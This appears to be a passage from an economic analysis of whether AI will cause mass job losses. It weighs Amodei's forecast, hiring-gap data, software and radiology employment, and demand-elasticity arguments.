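In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He repeated the entry-level forecast in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and explained why he expected AI to differ from earlier machines. He argued that AI improves much faster, so workers have less time to adjust. It also covers most kinds of mental work at once, so a displaced analyst cannot easily move to a similar job unaffected by AI. Finally, its developers quickly find and fix the weaknesses that would otherwise leave tasks for people.

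Amodei distinguishes a single task from a whole job. As in his forecast about code, he expects people to keep the remaining tasks for a time and then lose those too. His argument is weaker on demand. He published no calculation behind the 10 to 20 percent unemployment figure, which is hard to reach through losses of entry-level office jobs alone.

The American workforce is about 170 million people, so 10 percent unemployment means roughly 17 million out of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If a quarter of those were entry-level (a made-up share) and half of those entry-level jobs disappeared, about 4 million people would lose work, adding a little over 2 points to the unemployment rate. A broader definition of office work would raise the figure. Even so, unemployment of 10 percent or more would probably also require heavy losses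 among experienced workers, or a recession.

The five years end in May 2030. So far, the process appears slower and less visible than the one he described. The count that Irwin and Brown cite comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that a former commerce secretary co-founded. According to the report, there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That fall accounts for just under half of the gap, and the rest is jobs that were never added.

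The report's researchers say the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off. If 100 of a firm's 1,000 staff leave each year and it replaces only 60 of them, it will have about 880 after three years without laying anyone off. The people it did not hire may have found other work, stayed in education or stopped looking. Only people without work who are looking for it count as unemployed, so a fall in hiring can go on for some time before it shows in the unemployment rate.

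Software employment is especially vulnerable to employers leaving vacancies unfilled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers, but only about 18,500 of them come from growth. The rest arise when people retire or change occupation. If employers left a quarter of those replacement vacancies empty, employment would decline slightly instead of growing.

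The 1.5 million is still weak evidence about AI. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The figure also relies on extending the 2005 to 2019 trend in a straight line for seven years, which ignores the ageing of the workforce. The figures on beginners are more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This agrees with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records, but the drop is far smaller than a loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

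### Experts at every task

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow it down. Before the update, even the author with the shortest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance of that happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

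Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at a leading laboratory. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. If AI doubled the pace, two years of ordinary progress would take one, and the better AI available at the end of that year might double the pace again. This effect is weaker if some research tasks are hard to automate, as they have been at OpenAI.

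AI can often do some of a job's tasks without replacing the whole job. The forecast mostly avoids this problem, because if AI does virtually every task better than an expert, few tasks are left that a person does better. But the forecast is about ability. Expecting job losses from it also requires assuming that running the AI costs less than paying a person, that the law allows it to work alone, and that customers accept the result. Imaging software read chest X-rays more accurately than most radiologists years ago, and hospitals still employ radiologists to read them. Programmers have less protection, since no law stops a company from acting on the updated forecast as soon as it proves right.

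### Why the collapse could still come

The United States had more radiologists on 27 October 2026, the latest date Hinton's forecast allowed, than when he made it. People who expect a collapse can reasonably reply that he got the date wrong.

The argument starts from the point that employment can rise until machines take a worker's last task, as pay can in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model. In the simple demand model from the start, with an elasticity of 1.5 and machines that work at no cost, automating half of a worker's tasks doubles productivity and raises employment by 41 percent. When machines do 90 percent of the tasks, each worker produces ten times as much and employment more than triples. When they also do the final tenth, employment drops to zero.

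Demand would not stay that elastic through a tenfold fall in price, so a tripling is unrealistic, but the direction of the change matters more than its size. In this model, employment and pay rise both in a safe occupation and in one that is about to collapse, so the record of the past ten years does not show which kind an occupation is.

Programmers could lose their jobs to AI sooner than radiologists, because no law requires a person to sign off on their work. The rules protect radiologists only as long as they stay in place, as Mitchell Katz's proposal for New York's mammograms showed.

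Jobs can also decline before automation is complete if demand stops growing fast enough. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen traced the American cotton, steel and car industries over periods of up to two centuries. During the nineteenth century, machines eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the country had four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830. Cotton jobs kept growing into the twentieth century and then declined. Steel jobs peaked around the middle of the century and then declined, and car jobs levelled off some decades later. Productivity rose throughout, but customers' response to lower prices weakened.

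Once people had bought a second set of clothes, then curtains and upholstery, they had most of the cloth they wanted. A made-up example shows how the turn happens. It starts with 100 workers, and in each row the labour needed per unit halves, which halves the price.

| Price | Units people buy | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 2.5 | 90 | 225 |
| 1.25 | 100 | 125 |
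| 0.63 | 100 | 63 |

The technology improves at the same rate in every row, but the first halving doubles employment, the second increases it much more slowly, and the third cuts it by almost half. Growth in coder employment has slowed from 4.9 to 1 percent a year. We would expect a slowdown like this during the third halving, but also at the end of a hiring boom, and three years of data are not enough to tell which explains it.

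The number of bank tellers held steady for about three decades and then fell sharply, so a long delay can end. But cotton weaving lasted a century after the machines arrived, and a collapse that far off should not affect anyone's choice of career today. The claim that a collapse is still coming can also be repeated every year without being proved wrong, so it is useful only if it includes signs to look for.

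### Unmet demand, responsibility and new tasks

One reply is that people want far more software and scans than they get. Britain's long waits for scans show that this is true of radiology at present. But once hospitals clear the backlog, they will need only enough radiologists to handle new scans. The reply therefore needs evidence that doctors keep ordering more scans per patient where waits are short, and that insurers and governments keep paying for them.

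The test is harder for software. If developers' productivity kept growing at 6 percent a year, after twenty years customers would have to buy more than three times as much software as they do now to keep the same number of developers employed. Bessen's estimate of output growth since 2003 is compatible with that, but it combines the effects of lower prices, new products and a growing economy. Evidence that isolated customers' response to price would be stronger. The number of jobs would also depend on how much of the additional software professional developers wrote and how much amateurs made with agents.

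Another reply is that somebody has to be legally accountable. In *Physicians*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, Nathan Metzger expects this need to help keep physicians in work. Another forecaster there, Ľuboš Saloky, expects the number of physicians to grow modestly, with AI making no significant difference in either direction.

Requiring a person to take responsibility guarantees that someone will be employed, but it doesn't determine how many people are needed. If the law still required a signature but AI drafted the report and the doctor needed one minute to check it, a radiologist could sign 480 studies in eight hours, far more than the 150 to 200 that Jeff Chang used to read in a night. The argument that responsibility protects jobs therefore depends on careful checking staying slow. The Royal College of Radiologists' survey offers some evidence for this, since few departments said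 that AI had cut their workload. The argument also depends on insurers continuing to refuse to cover software that works alone, but the maker of the eye screener IDx-DR has already accepted liability for its product's mistakes, under narrow conditions.

In software, the company usually decides who is responsible for a failure, and one senior developer could answer for the output of many agents. Better evidence would come from companies that have used agents for several years. If they cut back on reviewers and did not have more failures, the need for a responsible person would not protect many jobs.

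The last reply is that new tasks will appear, as they always have. The Bureau's projections give this some support. Between 2025 and 2035 it projects growth of 34.6 percent for data scientists and 21.8 percent for computer and information research scientists, and it expects employers to need both groups to build and use AI. These occupations are small, however, and could not make up for a large fall in developer jobs. In its previous round of projections, the Bureau forecast 82,500 additional data scientists over ten years, compared with 267,700 additional software developers.

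New tasks protect jobs only while people do them better or more cheaply than machines. In the twentieth century, new tasks usually went to people at first, because someone had to design a machine before it could take them over. A general-purpose AI agent can attempt a new task as soon as someone thinks of it. Developers have only recently begun instructing agents and reviewing their code, and companies are already building agents to do both. To test this argument, researchers could count the new tasks in an occupation each year and measure how long people keep each one before AI takes it over. If that time is getting shorter, the last century is a poor guide to what will happen next.
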